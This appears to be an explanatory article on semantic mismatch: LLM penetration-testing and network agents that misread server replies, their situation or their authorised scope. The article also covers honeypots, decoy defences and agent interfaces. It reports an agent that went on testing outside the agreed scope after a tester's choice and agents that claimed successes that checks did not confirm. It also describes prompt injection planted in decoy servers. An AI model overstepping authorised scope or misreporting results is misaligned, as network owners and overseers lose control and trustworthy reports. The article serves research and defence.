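# Semantic mismatch between language models and open security environments

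## What semantic mismatch is and how an agent meets it in a network

Large language models can now work through a computer network largely on their own, looking for weaknesses or keeping intruders out. They have learned from text what commands, error messages and network replies usually mean, but these can mean something else in a particular network. Semantic mismatch is a difference between how a model interprets an observation or action and what that observation or action means in the network where the model is working. A model that acts on the usual meaning may fail, report something false or do damage.

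*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a clear case of semantic mismatch. Ten security professionals and several AI systems, including the researchers' own ARTEMIS, looked for weaknesses in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. ARTEMIS tried to log in to a server with default passwords, which manufacturers set and owners often forget to change. The server returned "200 OK", and ARTEMIS wrongly reported that the passwords worked. The server had redirected ARTEMIS to the login page after each failed login, and the 200 meant only that this page had loaded successfully. The paper calls the case trivial for a person with a graphical browser, who would see the login form again.

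A web server begins every reply with a three-digit status code. The code 200 means that the server has handled the request, which doesn't by itself mean that a login succeeded. Many sites answer a wrong password with a different code, though, so reading 200 as "logged in" often works.

### What an agent sees of a network

ARTEMIS is an agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools. During a run, the agent repeatedly reads the latest output, decides what it shows, and picks a next step, such as a scan or a login attempt. A tool then carries out that step and returns new output. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory, instructions and any sub-agents, is called the scaffold.

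In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) split this loop into a planner to pick the step, an executor to turn it into a command and run it, and a perceptor to turn tool output and error messages into something the planner can use. They note that a separate perceptor is unnecessary when a language model does all the planning, because the model can take the raw text directly. However, a wrong reading can then enter the plan without a separate component to catch it.

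The agent never has the whole network in view. Testers discover a network's layout piece by piece, as Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, point out, and they do not know how a machine is set up until they scan it. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, had already treated the planning of attacks as planning under incomplete knowledge. The initials stand for partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on partial information. Its main parts are:

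- the possible states *s* of the network (which machines exist, what they run, what access the agent has);
- the actions *a* open to the agent;
- a transition function *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*;
- an observation function *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*), the probability of seeing output *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*;
- a reward, which expresses the goal.

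Since the agent cannot see *s*, it keeps a belief *b*(*s*), a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every action:

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s′*, *a*) × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), summed over all *s*.

A language model does not compute this sum. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats the agent's history, the record of its actions and their results, as its belief state. Once that record includes "the default password works", the agent's later steps rely on it.

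The formula is useful because it separates not knowing *s* from having the wrong *O*. Anyone who tests a network ordinarily doesn't know *s*, and more observation helps. An agent with the wrong *O* is worse off because it connects outputs with the wrong states. Further observations of the same kind only add to the error, so ten login pages that all return 200 would give it ten false findings.

### Puzzles, ranges and live networks

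A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its glossary entry *penetration testing* that such tests often involve real attacks on real systems and data. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages. The tester usually starts with reconnaissance, lists services and entry points, exploits a weakness to gain access, and then uses that access to gain higher privileges or reach other machines. The paper also explains that researchers seldom study real tests because commercial ones end in confidential reports about proprietary systems, and much of what happens in them is hard to reproduce.

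Researchers therefore turn to substitutes. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle built to be solvable. Finding a secret string, the flag, proves success. A cyber range is a network of machines built for training or testing. GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a widely used range, imitates a company's Windows network with five machines. Deng and colleagues consider it the current benchmark closest to a real company, though it leaves out time pressure and social engineering (tricking staff). A live network has real users and may have no weaknesses.

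| | CTF task | Cyber range | Live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, by design | Usually; the builders include weaknesses | Nobody knows beforehand |
| What is the goal? | Find the flag | Usually explicit, such as control of certain machines | Find what matters, within an agreed scope |
| What proves success? | The flag | Criteria that researchers set in advance | The tester's judgement of the evidence |
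| Who else is affected? | Nobody | Nobody, if the range is isolated | The network's users and owners |

The bottom row is easy to underrate. Lin and colleagues warn that a large scan can slow down critical services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would. For this reason, one of the researchers watched their agents throughout the runs and could stop them, while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. Staying within scope is also difficult. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that the authorised part of a real network may be only a piece of a larger connected whole, so the tester has to keep checking whether the next step is still allowed.

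In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the flag and the scoring software help correct semantic mismatch. An agent that mistakes a login page for an open account will find no flag behind it, and the scoring software will reject whatever it submits. A live network provides no such automatic correction, so the false finding goes into a report for somebody to check.

Agents can misjudge their results even when the goal is well defined. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*, tested three systems against 20 publicly known weaknesses in a cyber range, for a total of 360 runs. The systems claimed success in 132 runs, but manual checks confirmed only 69. Unsupported evidence accounted for a good part of the other 63, but some were guesses or results reached by an invalid route, so the 63 can't all be counted as misreadings.

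### Where the term begins and ends

"Semantic mismatch" has no settled definition in the research literature, and related terms overlap with it only partly. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agents' work, uses "API semantic mismatch" for a well-formed reply that doesn't match what the agent wanted because a tool mishandled the request. In one example, a search for medical papers from 2020 returned papers from 2024. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures "state mismatch", in which the planning and acting parts of one system disagree about the current state. With screenshots as input and the same model in both roles, it found rates of 26.5% for Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measure misses cases where both parts agree but are wrong, so it would detect ARTEMIS's error only if another part of the system had read the page correctly.

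Other papers describe mismatches closer to ordinary language. *False Friends in the Shell* (2026) describes "semantic confusion" over emoticons in requests to a model. It reports an average confusion rate of 38.6%, with file deletion among the most prone tasks. In an invented example from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and another tells the public that power is back. The paper calls this a "semantic gap", a phrase Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson had used in network security for the missing step from a detector's output to what it means for the network's operator.

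Semantic mismatch is different from plain ignorance of a technology. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), a participant at a large demonstration network asked a chatbot for the basic settings of a Cisco 8000 router. The model assumed the wrong operating system and produced commands with the wrong structure. The router's manual would have corrected the mistake, whichever network the router was in. ARTEMIS lacked only a fact about one server, which no general manual for the web contains.

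The boundary is not sharp, though. The audit by Yu and colleagues has a category called "vulnerability semantic misbinding", for runs in which a system ties a known weakness to the wrong page, component or precondition of its target. This sounds very close to semantic mismatch, but their example is more a failure of recall than of reading, since the model attributed a catalogued flaw in the monitoring program Zabbix to a different program, phpMyAdmin.

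Hostile input differs from the university's login page because someone designed it to fool an agent. Heckel (2024) placed commands meant for attacking agents in the greeting that a decoy server sends to anyone who connects. This is a defensive use of prompt injection, the planting of commands for a model in text that it will read. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) studies honeypots, decoy machines that can pass an agent's first screening and use up its allotted attempts. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) also distinguishes errors of understanding from adversarial input, but notes that adversarial input makes such errors worse. This distinction affects the remedy because a person who plants decoys can change them once agents learn to spot them.

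Unfamiliar input can cause misreadings, but it doesn't always. When the data a model meets in use differ from the data it was trained on, researchers call the difference distribution shift. At the same university, modern browsers refused to load an old server because its encryption was outdated. The human testers gave up, but ARTEMIS got in. Familiar input can also be misread. "200 OK" is one of the most common replies on the web, and the agent misread it partly because it had no reason to treat it as unusual.

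### The three forms

The login case shows the form of mismatch in which an agent misreads an observation. In the terms of the formula, the agent has the wrong *O*. The audit by Yu and colleagues includes a very similar run, in which a system sent an attack to a server, received status code 500, which reports a fault on the server, and carried on as if its command had run. Tool output can also be misleading. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) records mistakes in a command's parameters that produced what looked like network errors. It also describes programs that stopped to wait for typed input, received none, and timed out ten minutes later. An agent could easily blame the network in either case when the cause was its own command. Agents defending a simulated network in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) also misread how far an intruder had got, even though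 their instructions described the rules of the simulation.

An agent can also read everything correctly and still misjudge what an action will do, which amounts to having the wrong *P*. Router manufacturers, for example, implement similar functions with different default behaviour. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) calls the result "semantic drift" and observes that models generally get no training on such inconsistencies. An agent can also misjudge how an action affects other people. An agent trained on puzzles treats a scan as a way to gather information, but on a busy live network a scan may also slow the service for other users.

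An agent can also make the broader mistake of misjudging its situation, including what kind of task it has, who is present or what it may do. The replication report *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) describes an agent that prepared a phishing campaign inside a test network with no outgoing mail server and no real users to answer. The plan made some sense as tradecraft, but it could not have worked there. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, taking real people and machines for part of an exercise, wastes less time but can do much more harm.

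An agent's situation also includes what it has permission to do. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a model offered a human tester several options, one of which lay outside the authorised networks. When the tester picked that option, the model treated the choice as authorisation and went on testing even after recognising that the original scope did not include that network. The tester's choice could not widen what the network's owner had agreed to, and the model had the agreed scope in its instructions. The case is arguable, though, because a human assistant might have taken the choice as an order.

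It is hard to know how often testers run into such errors. In the survey that accompanies that experiment, 37.1% of the 159 respondents who used language models put "environment or attack-direction misunderstanding" among their one or two most frequent problems. This shows that practitioners recognise the problem, but it doesn't measure how often it occurs per test. The category is also broader than semantic mismatch, and the respondents were volunteers, nearly all of whom answered from mainland China.

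### The login case in numbers

Bayes' rule shows what a 200 is worth as evidence. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that default passwords work on 5% of servers, and that a successful login returns 200 in 99% of cases. Suppose also that the server is of the kind the agent expects, where a failed login returns 200 in only 1% of cases. Then

P(success | 200) = (0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0495 / 0.0590 ≈ 84%.

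An agent that reported a success here would usually be right. Now take a server that answers every failed login with the login page and a 200. Only one number changes, from 0.01 to 1:

P(success | 200) = (0.05 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.0495 / 0.9995 ≈ 5%.

The agent already put the chance that the password would work at five per cent before trying it. On this server, a 200 response gives the agent practically no information about whether the login succeeded, however often the agent sees it.

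In practice the agent does not know which kind of server it faces. If one server in ten behaves in the second way (again an invented figure), failed logins return 200 in 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.9% of cases, and the probability of success after a 200 is about 32%. Allowing that some login pages work differently is therefore enough reason for the agent to hold back its report, even if it has no particular suspicion of this server.

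The agent can tell the two servers apart by trying to log in with a made-up user name and password. The expected kind of server will almost always refuse the attempt with a code other than 200, while the other kind will return 200 again. If the made-up login also gets a 200, the probability that the default password worked drops from 32% to about 5%. If the server refuses it, the probability rises to 84%. Using a made-up user name also prevents repeated failures from locking a real person out of an account. The agent could also test the default login itself by checking whether the returned page still contains the login form, or by requesting a page that only a logged-in user can open.

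Real figures of this kind are hard to get, as Wang and colleagues note about the scan and exploit probabilities that formal planners need. The comparison does not require them, because an agent only has to notice that two replies are the same. Agents have not been good at this. In *HackWorld* (2025), which tested them on vulnerable web applications, they could read pages and tool output well enough but often failed to combine clues, and they left some unused, such as differences between status codes.

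## The view that learned models are a poor fit for open networks

One explanation of semantic mismatch is that learning itself causes it. A learned model generalises from examples, and an open network keeps producing cases the examples did not cover, because software changes, attackers adapt and each site has its own rules. Researchers made this argument long before anyone built agents from language models. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few network operators used machine learning to find intruders, despite the many research papers on how to do it.

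Sommer and Paxson were writing about anomaly detectors, programs that learn what a network's normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Machine learning already worked well for recommending products, recognising printed text and filtering spam. They argued that finding attacks is much harder, for five reasons: errors have serious consequences, training data is scarce, operators can't tell from an alarm what it means, traffic varies enormously, and sound evaluation is difficult.

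### The five obstacles

A bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be ruinous. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when a detector seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day and ten of them are hostile. A detector that catches all ten but flags one in a thousand harmless connections will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real.

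Training data for detecting new attacks is scarce because nobody has examples of them yet. A spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and wanted mail, but a detector of new attacks has to learn from normal traffic alone and treat whatever doesn't fit as suspicious. This relies on the closed-world assumption that the known cases are all the cases there are. If the training traffic contained every kind of harmless activity, anything else would have to be an attack. In practice it doesn't, so a new backup program can look as unfamiliar as an intruder.

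Even a well-founded alarm shows only that some traffic is unusual, but the operator wants to know whether it is an attack or breaks a rule. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap and traced part of it to local policy. One of their examples is peer-to-peer traffic, in which users' computers exchange files directly. Some sites ban it, while others tolerate it as long as nobody shares inappropriate material or uses too much bandwidth, often without writing down what counts as inappropriate or too much. Because the same traffic can be a violation at one site and harmless at another, violations can't be identified from the traffic alone.

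Traffic also varies far more than most people expect. Its volume, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change greatly within hours at a single site, which makes it hard to define what is normal for a detector. Averages over longer periods are steadier but can hide a small attack.

Evaluation was difficult partly because organisations rarely share their traffic, which contains private communications. In 2010 the main public data sets still dated from 1998 and 1999 and came from a simulated network, so a good score on them gave an operator little reason to expect good results elsewhere. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to give a detector a narrow task and to find out why it produced its results, but they did not reject machine learning for security.

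### When the same input has two correct readings

Learning theory gives a more exact version of the peer-to-peer problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what happens when a model learns in one setting, the source *S*, and works in another, the target *T*. Each setting has its own distribution of inputs and its own correct labels for them. A rule *h* sorts inputs into two classes, such as allowed and banned, and its errors ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) and ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) are the probabilities that it picks the wrong class in each setting. Apart from a term that allows for limited samples, their bound is

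ε<sub>T</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(*h*) + ½ *d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

Here *d* is a distance between the two input distributions. It counts only differences that could affect the rules under consideration, and researchers can estimate it without knowing any correct labels, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The term λ is the joint error, meaning the sum of the errors that the best single rule for both settings makes in the two of them:

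λ = min over all rules *h′* of [ε<sub>S</sub>(*h′*) + ε<sub>T</sub>(*h′*)].

Suppose two sites have identical traffic, 20% of it peer-to-peer, which site A allows and site B bans. A model trained at A lets everything through and makes no errors there. The distance *d* is zero because the traffic is the same. However, any rule based only on the traffic must label each peer-to-peer connection either allowed, which is wrong at B, or banned, which is wrong at A, so even the best rule has a joint error of 20%. The bound on the error at B is 0 + 0 + 0.2, and the model from A reaches it by misclassifying exactly 20% of the connections there. Neither more training data from A nor a better traffic classifier would help.

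Nobody can measure λ in advance without correct labels from the new setting, and those labels are missing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this kind of term as impossible to estimate and as reflecting how hard the adaptation is from the start. Ben-David and colleagues expected the labels in the two settings to differ little in practice. In their example, a spam filter can adapt to a new user because users generally agree on what spam is. Sommer and Paxson argue, in effect, that correct labels are not this consistent across networks.

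The joint error also depends on how the inputs are represented. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a small example. The old inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. The new inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. A rule that assigns 1 only to numbers between −½ and 1½ is right in both settings, so λ is zero. Shifting both sets of numbers onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the inputs match perfectly, but numbers in the upper half should then get a 1 in the old setting and a 0 in the new one, and the reverse holds in the lower half. The two errors of any rule now add up to 1, so a rule that does better in the old setting does worse in the new one.

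The shift erased the information that distinguished the two settings. A bare "200 OK", as in the university login case, lacks context in much the same way until the agent looks at the page that came with it. If a model instead receives each site's policy together with the traffic, one rule can be right at both sites and λ falls to zero. But the inputs from the two sites are then easy to tell apart, which makes *d* large, and the bound no longer guarantees anything about a policy the model has never encountered.

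The bound is only a guide for language models. It assumes rules with two possible outputs, a limited class of such rules, and samples drawn independently from each setting. A language model writes free text and has learned from many settings at once, and an agent's next input depends on what it has just done. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so a large λ removes the guarantee of success but doesn't prove that a particular model will fail.

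### The case against language models

*Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) describes current forms of several of the old obstacles. Three of its five authors work at the security company CrowdStrike. Its main example is static analysis, in which an analyst judges whether a program is malicious without running it. The work requires hundreds of tools, some of which analysts wrote for a single purpose. A single program can amount to billions of tokens, the small units into which a language model divides its input. An experienced analyst may need hours to weeks to examine one program in detail, and even experts may disagree about the correct label.

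Disputed labels are directly relevant to semantic mismatch, because a model can hardly learn the right reading when experts have not agreed on one. Scale matters less because it is mostly a problem of computing power. It causes a misreading only when the model has to drop the part of the input needed to find the right reading.

The paper's most relevant idea is the "shadow structure", in which bugs, settings and undocumented functions make a system behave differently from how its designers intended. For example, operating systems often do not follow the published specification for program files, and authors of malicious software exploit the differences. A model that has learned the usual meaning from the specification may therefore be wrong about what a file does on a particular machine. Raff and colleagues add that a customer's network changes from day to day as people add users and alter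 systems. What a model learned about which systems are protected can therefore conflict with newer information. They see these problems as a good test for AI, not as proof that it must fail, and they mention XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester that reached first place on a ranking of people and systems that report security flaws for rewards.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, discuss similar difficulties as an objection to their own proposal. Records of complex attacks on real systems are hard to get, partly because publishing them raises ethical problems. Agents tend to fall back on common command-line and search tools when the job needs specialist ones. Security work often involves rare tasks and tasks unlike anything in the training data, and attackers' changing methods can cause distribution shifts that existing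 models cannot handle. They concede that large models reduce this last problem.

That concession has proved important. In February 2026, the best result that Zhuo and colleagues listed for CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known serious flaws, was 12.5%. In November, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) reported in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* that Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of the 40 applications (65%) when nobody defended them. The two tests may have differed in their details, but anyone who argues from what models cannot yet do must account for changes of this size.

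*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measured a related weakness. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on extracting facts from 350 reports on attacks by 86 hacking groups. The reports averaged 3,009 words, whereas earlier studies with better results had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. For each report, the model had to identify the group, the campaign (the group together with a starting date), the catalogued vulnerabilities involved and the attack vector (the way in). Precision is the share of the model's answers that were right, recall is the share of the right answers that it found, and F1 combines the two. The ranges cover the three models.

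| Fact to extract | Precision, no examples given | Recall, no examples given | F1, no examples given | F1 after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.68–0.80 |
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.67–0.87 |

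The models missed at least a tenth of the vulnerabilities, and about three in ten of those they named were wrong. Extra training on similar reports usually made their results worse, although it raised Gemini's F1 for attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. For answers about campaigns, GPT-4o's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, and by 48 points after extra training.

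Mezzi and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant detail. A report on one attack often mentions other groups that used the same method, or other methods that the same group used elsewhere, and the models treated these as part of the case at hand. This resembles semantic mismatch, since the same phrase can describe the present attack or an old one. The models made these errors in a small, closed setting, where the prompts listed the permitted attack vectors.

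However, the study only weakly supports the idea that learning itself is at fault. The facts the models got wrong were usually in the report, unlike the policy that determines whether peer-to-peer traffic is allowed. The models had no tools for checking their answers, and all three are now several generations old. The comparison with shorter texts also relies mainly on other researchers' studies, which used different data and tasks.

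### What an agent can do that a detector cannot

An anomaly detector only classifies the traffic it receives, whereas an agent with the necessary access can also send a second request, read the site's rules or ask the administrator what a machine is for. For example, an agent can test a doubtful login with a made-up password, or check whether the site allows peer-to-peer traffic before reporting a violation.

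The theory gives this reply some support. Ben-David and colleagues also studied learners that combine old examples with a few correctly labelled ones from the new setting. If α is the weight on the new examples, the difference between the weighted error and the error in the new setting is at most (1 − α)(½ *d* + λ). The distance between the settings and their disagreement about labels therefore both matter less as the learner relies more on the new examples. An agent that checks a reading on the spot also replaces general knowledge with local evidence, though it isn't training on labelled examples.

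*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025) describes how human analysts already compare alarms with other information, such as the affected machine's importance and known weaknesses. This closes much of the semantic gap for them, and an agent could in principle use the same records.

*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) measured how much better agents identify honeypots when told what the signs mean. Two groups of agents examined services on test networks and had to say which were honeypots. Both groups used the same models, tools and networks, but one group's prompt also explained what known signs of a honeypot mean and gave a classification rule. Agents without this guidance correctly identified 19% of the honeypots. Agents with it identified 97% and wrongly suspected the real service only 0.7% of the time. Both groups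 encountered the signs about equally often, so the agents without guidance had seen the evidence but failed to recognise it as a sign of deception.

This is strong evidence that a learned model's misreadings need not be permanent, but much weaker evidence that agents will find the missing knowledge themselves. The researchers knew which kinds of honeypot they had installed and supplied the interpretation in advance. On an unfamiliar network, someone would first have to know which local facts the agent needs.

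The reply weakens some of Sommer and Paxson's obstacles more than others. The lack of training data is now much less of an obstacle, because an agent can draw on general knowledge of computing and does not need labelled attacks from each site. It still needs facts about the local site, which no public training data contains. Agents that defend networks can practise in simulators, but somebody has to decide what the simulated network should look like.

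The semantic gap narrows where someone has written down the answer or a harmless test can reveal it. It stays open where the policy is vague, as Sommer and Paxson found policies often were. An agent can ask the operator what "too much" peer-to-peer traffic means, but it then relies on the operator to close the gap. The variety of traffic is less of a problem for an agent that examines one server at a time and can follow up anything odd. A defender who has to screen millions of connections can't investigate each one carefully, so the variety is still a problem there.

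Errors still do serious harm to defenders and authorised testers, and may do more than before, since an agent can disrupt a service where a detector could only raise a false alarm. Extra checks reduce mistakes but take time and can also disturb a network. Zhuo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply still profits when most attempts fail. An agent that misreads networks too often for a hospital to accept may therefore still be good enough for a criminal.

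An agent's ability to ask questions does not make sound evaluation any easier. It does not give researchers access to private networks, and it gives them more to test, because two runs on the same network may follow different paths. Raff and colleagues warn that any fixed benchmark is a snapshot that rewards systems for fitting it, while real attackers keep changing their methods.

### Changing the meaning on purpose

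Further checks help an agent only if the replies are accurate. Someone who controls a server can decide what its signs mean, and can rig the follow-up test too. Sommer and Paxson recognised that attackers might try to fool a learned detector, but they thought the risk small in many networks, because such an attack took a lot of skill and most attackers went after whatever was vulnerable. When the attacker is an agent, the defender can be the one who deceives, and doing so now takes little effort.

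Roh and colleagues built such a defence for web applications. Before any attack, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read an application's code and planned decoy pages, fake credentials and hints that led to them. This took a median of 7 to 16 minutes and about $2 per application, depending on the set-up. During an attack, a fixed program watched for visitors who touched a decoy, used a fake credential or attacked a part of the application that the agents had marked as risky. It then redirected everything those visitors did to a shadow, an isolated copy of the application containing a fake secret, so even successful exploits from then on ran against the copy.

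The defence cut successful break-ins by Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 applications to 5. The researchers had designed it with this attacker and these applications in mind, so they also tested it against ARTEX, an attack system that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. ARTEX broke into 20 of the 40 applications without the defence and none in 31 valid runs with it. On 20 new applications, the defence cut ARTEX's successes from 15 to none. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defence, including those against a more elaborate version, its exploit succeeded on the shadow while the real application stayed safe.

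The fall in break-ins mostly measures how well the rerouting worked, so ARTEX's reports are better evidence of semantic mismatch. In 30 of 120 planned runs against the defence, it presented a planted secret as genuine, despite instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In 20 of those 30 runs it had no working exploit, so the bait alone had fooled it. In five runs, its report correctly identified one item as a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. Roh and colleagues did not test human attackers, so the experiment cannot show that people would have done better.

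A faithful shadow copy is close to the worst case in the theory, because it is deliberately built to produce the same inputs as the real application when the correct interpretation is different. The agent may never detect the difference by sending requests to the copy, but outside information might reveal it, such as a description of the real secret or advance knowledge of how the decoys work. In *Rouxii*, the instructions that greatly helped the agents described widely available honeypots with known peculiarities. A copy made from the application itself may have fewer peculiarities.

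Deception can also mislead agents that are authorized to use the network. Defenders usually treat any use of a fake credential as a sign of attack, because legitimate users have no reason to touch one. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, found an exception in a small laboratory experiment. A legitimate agent had received the correct key in its instructions, but it found a planted key that looked like a leak, used that instead and lost its access. This happened in a single trial with a small model, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. But it does undermine the defenders' own closed-world assumption that only an intruder would use a fake credential.

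## The view that the fault lies in the interface between model and network

Another explanation of semantic mismatch is that models have enough knowledge but have to work at the wrong level of detail. Most agents type commands into a shell and read the text it returns. The model has to get every option of every command right and pick a few useful facts out of pages of output. If this explanation is right, the remedy is a better interface, the software that turns the model's decisions into commands and the tools' output into something the model can use.

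Builders of coding agents reached this idea earlier. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-agent, a system for fixing software that did much better with a small set of purpose-made actions than with a raw shell. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for the idea in network attacks.

### What went wrong at the command line

Singer and colleagues first ran existing attack systems on ten test networks. The best of these, ExpertPromptShell, gives a model a shell and instructions that the researchers wrote with a security expert. It obtained some of the target data in two of the ten networks when using Claude Sonnet 4.

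The researchers then compared the agent's logs from those two networks with solutions they had written by hand. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90% of the agent's commands were irrelevant, and it carried out 6 to 41% of the relevant tasks with wrong commands. They counted a task as relevant only if a successful attack required it, so a sensible check that led nowhere could count against the agent. On a live network, nobody could write a reference solution beforehand.

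Some of the irrelevant work came from misjudging the situation. PentestGPT, an older system that the researchers also tried, often advised deleting the command history on the tester's own computer, even though there was nobody to hide it from. Caldera, which uses no language model, frequently attacked the machine it was running on, so this kind of mistake isn't limited to language models.

Wrong commands can also cause semantic mismatch. If an agent writes an exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of a weakness) incorrectly, the attack fails even on a vulnerable server, and the agent may conclude that the server is safe. Singer and colleagues point out that the agent then also misses everything behind that server.

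Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that half of all servers have a certain weakness and that a correct exploit works on 95% of those. If a reliable program always runs the exploit correctly, the chance that a server is vulnerable after a failed attempt is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%.

If an agent writes the exploit correctly only 60% of the time, a vulnerable server falls in 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% of attempts, and the chance after a failure is

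(0.5 × 0.43) / (0.5 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 30%.

An agent that treats its own failed attempt as if a reliable tool had made it will give up on many servers too early. A better interface makes the usual interpretation of a failure correct without the model having to learn anything.

ExpertPromptShell also kept all output in its context, the text a model can take into account at once. In one run it executed 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues suspect that such long records make it hard for a model to stick to a plan.

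### Planning in five tasks

Their own system, Incalmo, uses a language model only as the planner. The model can order five tasks:

- scan a network for machines and vulnerable services;
- move to another machine;
- gain higher privileges on a machine;
- search a machine for passwords and valuable data;
- copy data out of the network.

The model writes short Python functions that call these tasks, so a single decision can cover many machines. For example, it might write a loop that scans every outward-facing network. Programs that contain no language model then carry out each task. The program for moving to another machine looks up the target's known weaknesses, finds a matching exploit in a library and runs it. Other software maintains the connections to machines that Incalmo has taken over.

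Most raw output stays out of the model's context. Parsers extract facts from the output of each task and store them in a structured database of machines and services, which the model can query. A second service uses this database to work out possible routes to a target.

One of the test networks is modeled on that of Equifax, the credit agency from which attackers stole personal data in 2017. Sonnet 4 ordered a scan, took over one of two web servers and found that it gave no further access. It then took over the other server, searched it and found passwords for 48 databases. It used the passwords to reach the databases and copied out the data through a web server.

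### The test on 40 networks

The full test used MHBench, a benchmark that Singer and colleagues built from 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They modelled 10 on real attacks and common layouts and generated the other 30 with a program, checking that every target had a route to it. Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell, both using Sonnet 4, had five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network. Incalmo succeeded in 37 networks and ExpertPromptShell in 3.

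"Success" meant reaching at least one target in at least one of the five attempts. Incalmo reached every target in only nine networks, even counting all five attempts together, but in 28 networks it reached at least one target in each of the five attempts. ExpertPromptShell did not reach more than 24% of the targets in any network.

The researchers removed some parts to find out which ones mattered, then repeated the test on the ten hand-designed networks with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

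| Version of Incalmo | Networks with a success, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6 to 9, depending on the model |
| Planner cannot query the database or the route finder | 1 to 5 fewer than the complete version |
| Planner has 19 low-level actions in place of the five tasks | None, with any model |

The last row is the best evidence for the interface view. The 19 actions were ready-made, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, so the models did not have to write exploits. They could still query the database and the route finder. Even so, none could combine the small steps into an attack.

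The choice of model mattered much less than the interface. With the complete Incalmo system, small models reached every target in five of the ten networks, while larger models using ExpertPromptShell did so in none. On the Equifax copy, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 extracted all the data from the databases with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 with only a shell obtained a single file.

Bracciale and colleagues tested the same idea on an agent that configures a network. The agent had to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. The model, instructions and step limit stayed the same, and only the means of acting changed. With a raw shell, the agent failed in all six runs, although it set up about 85% of the required connections each time. With an interface that accepted one structured request for the whole service, it succeeded in all six. If the interfaces were equally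 good, all six differences would favor the same one with a probability of 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%.

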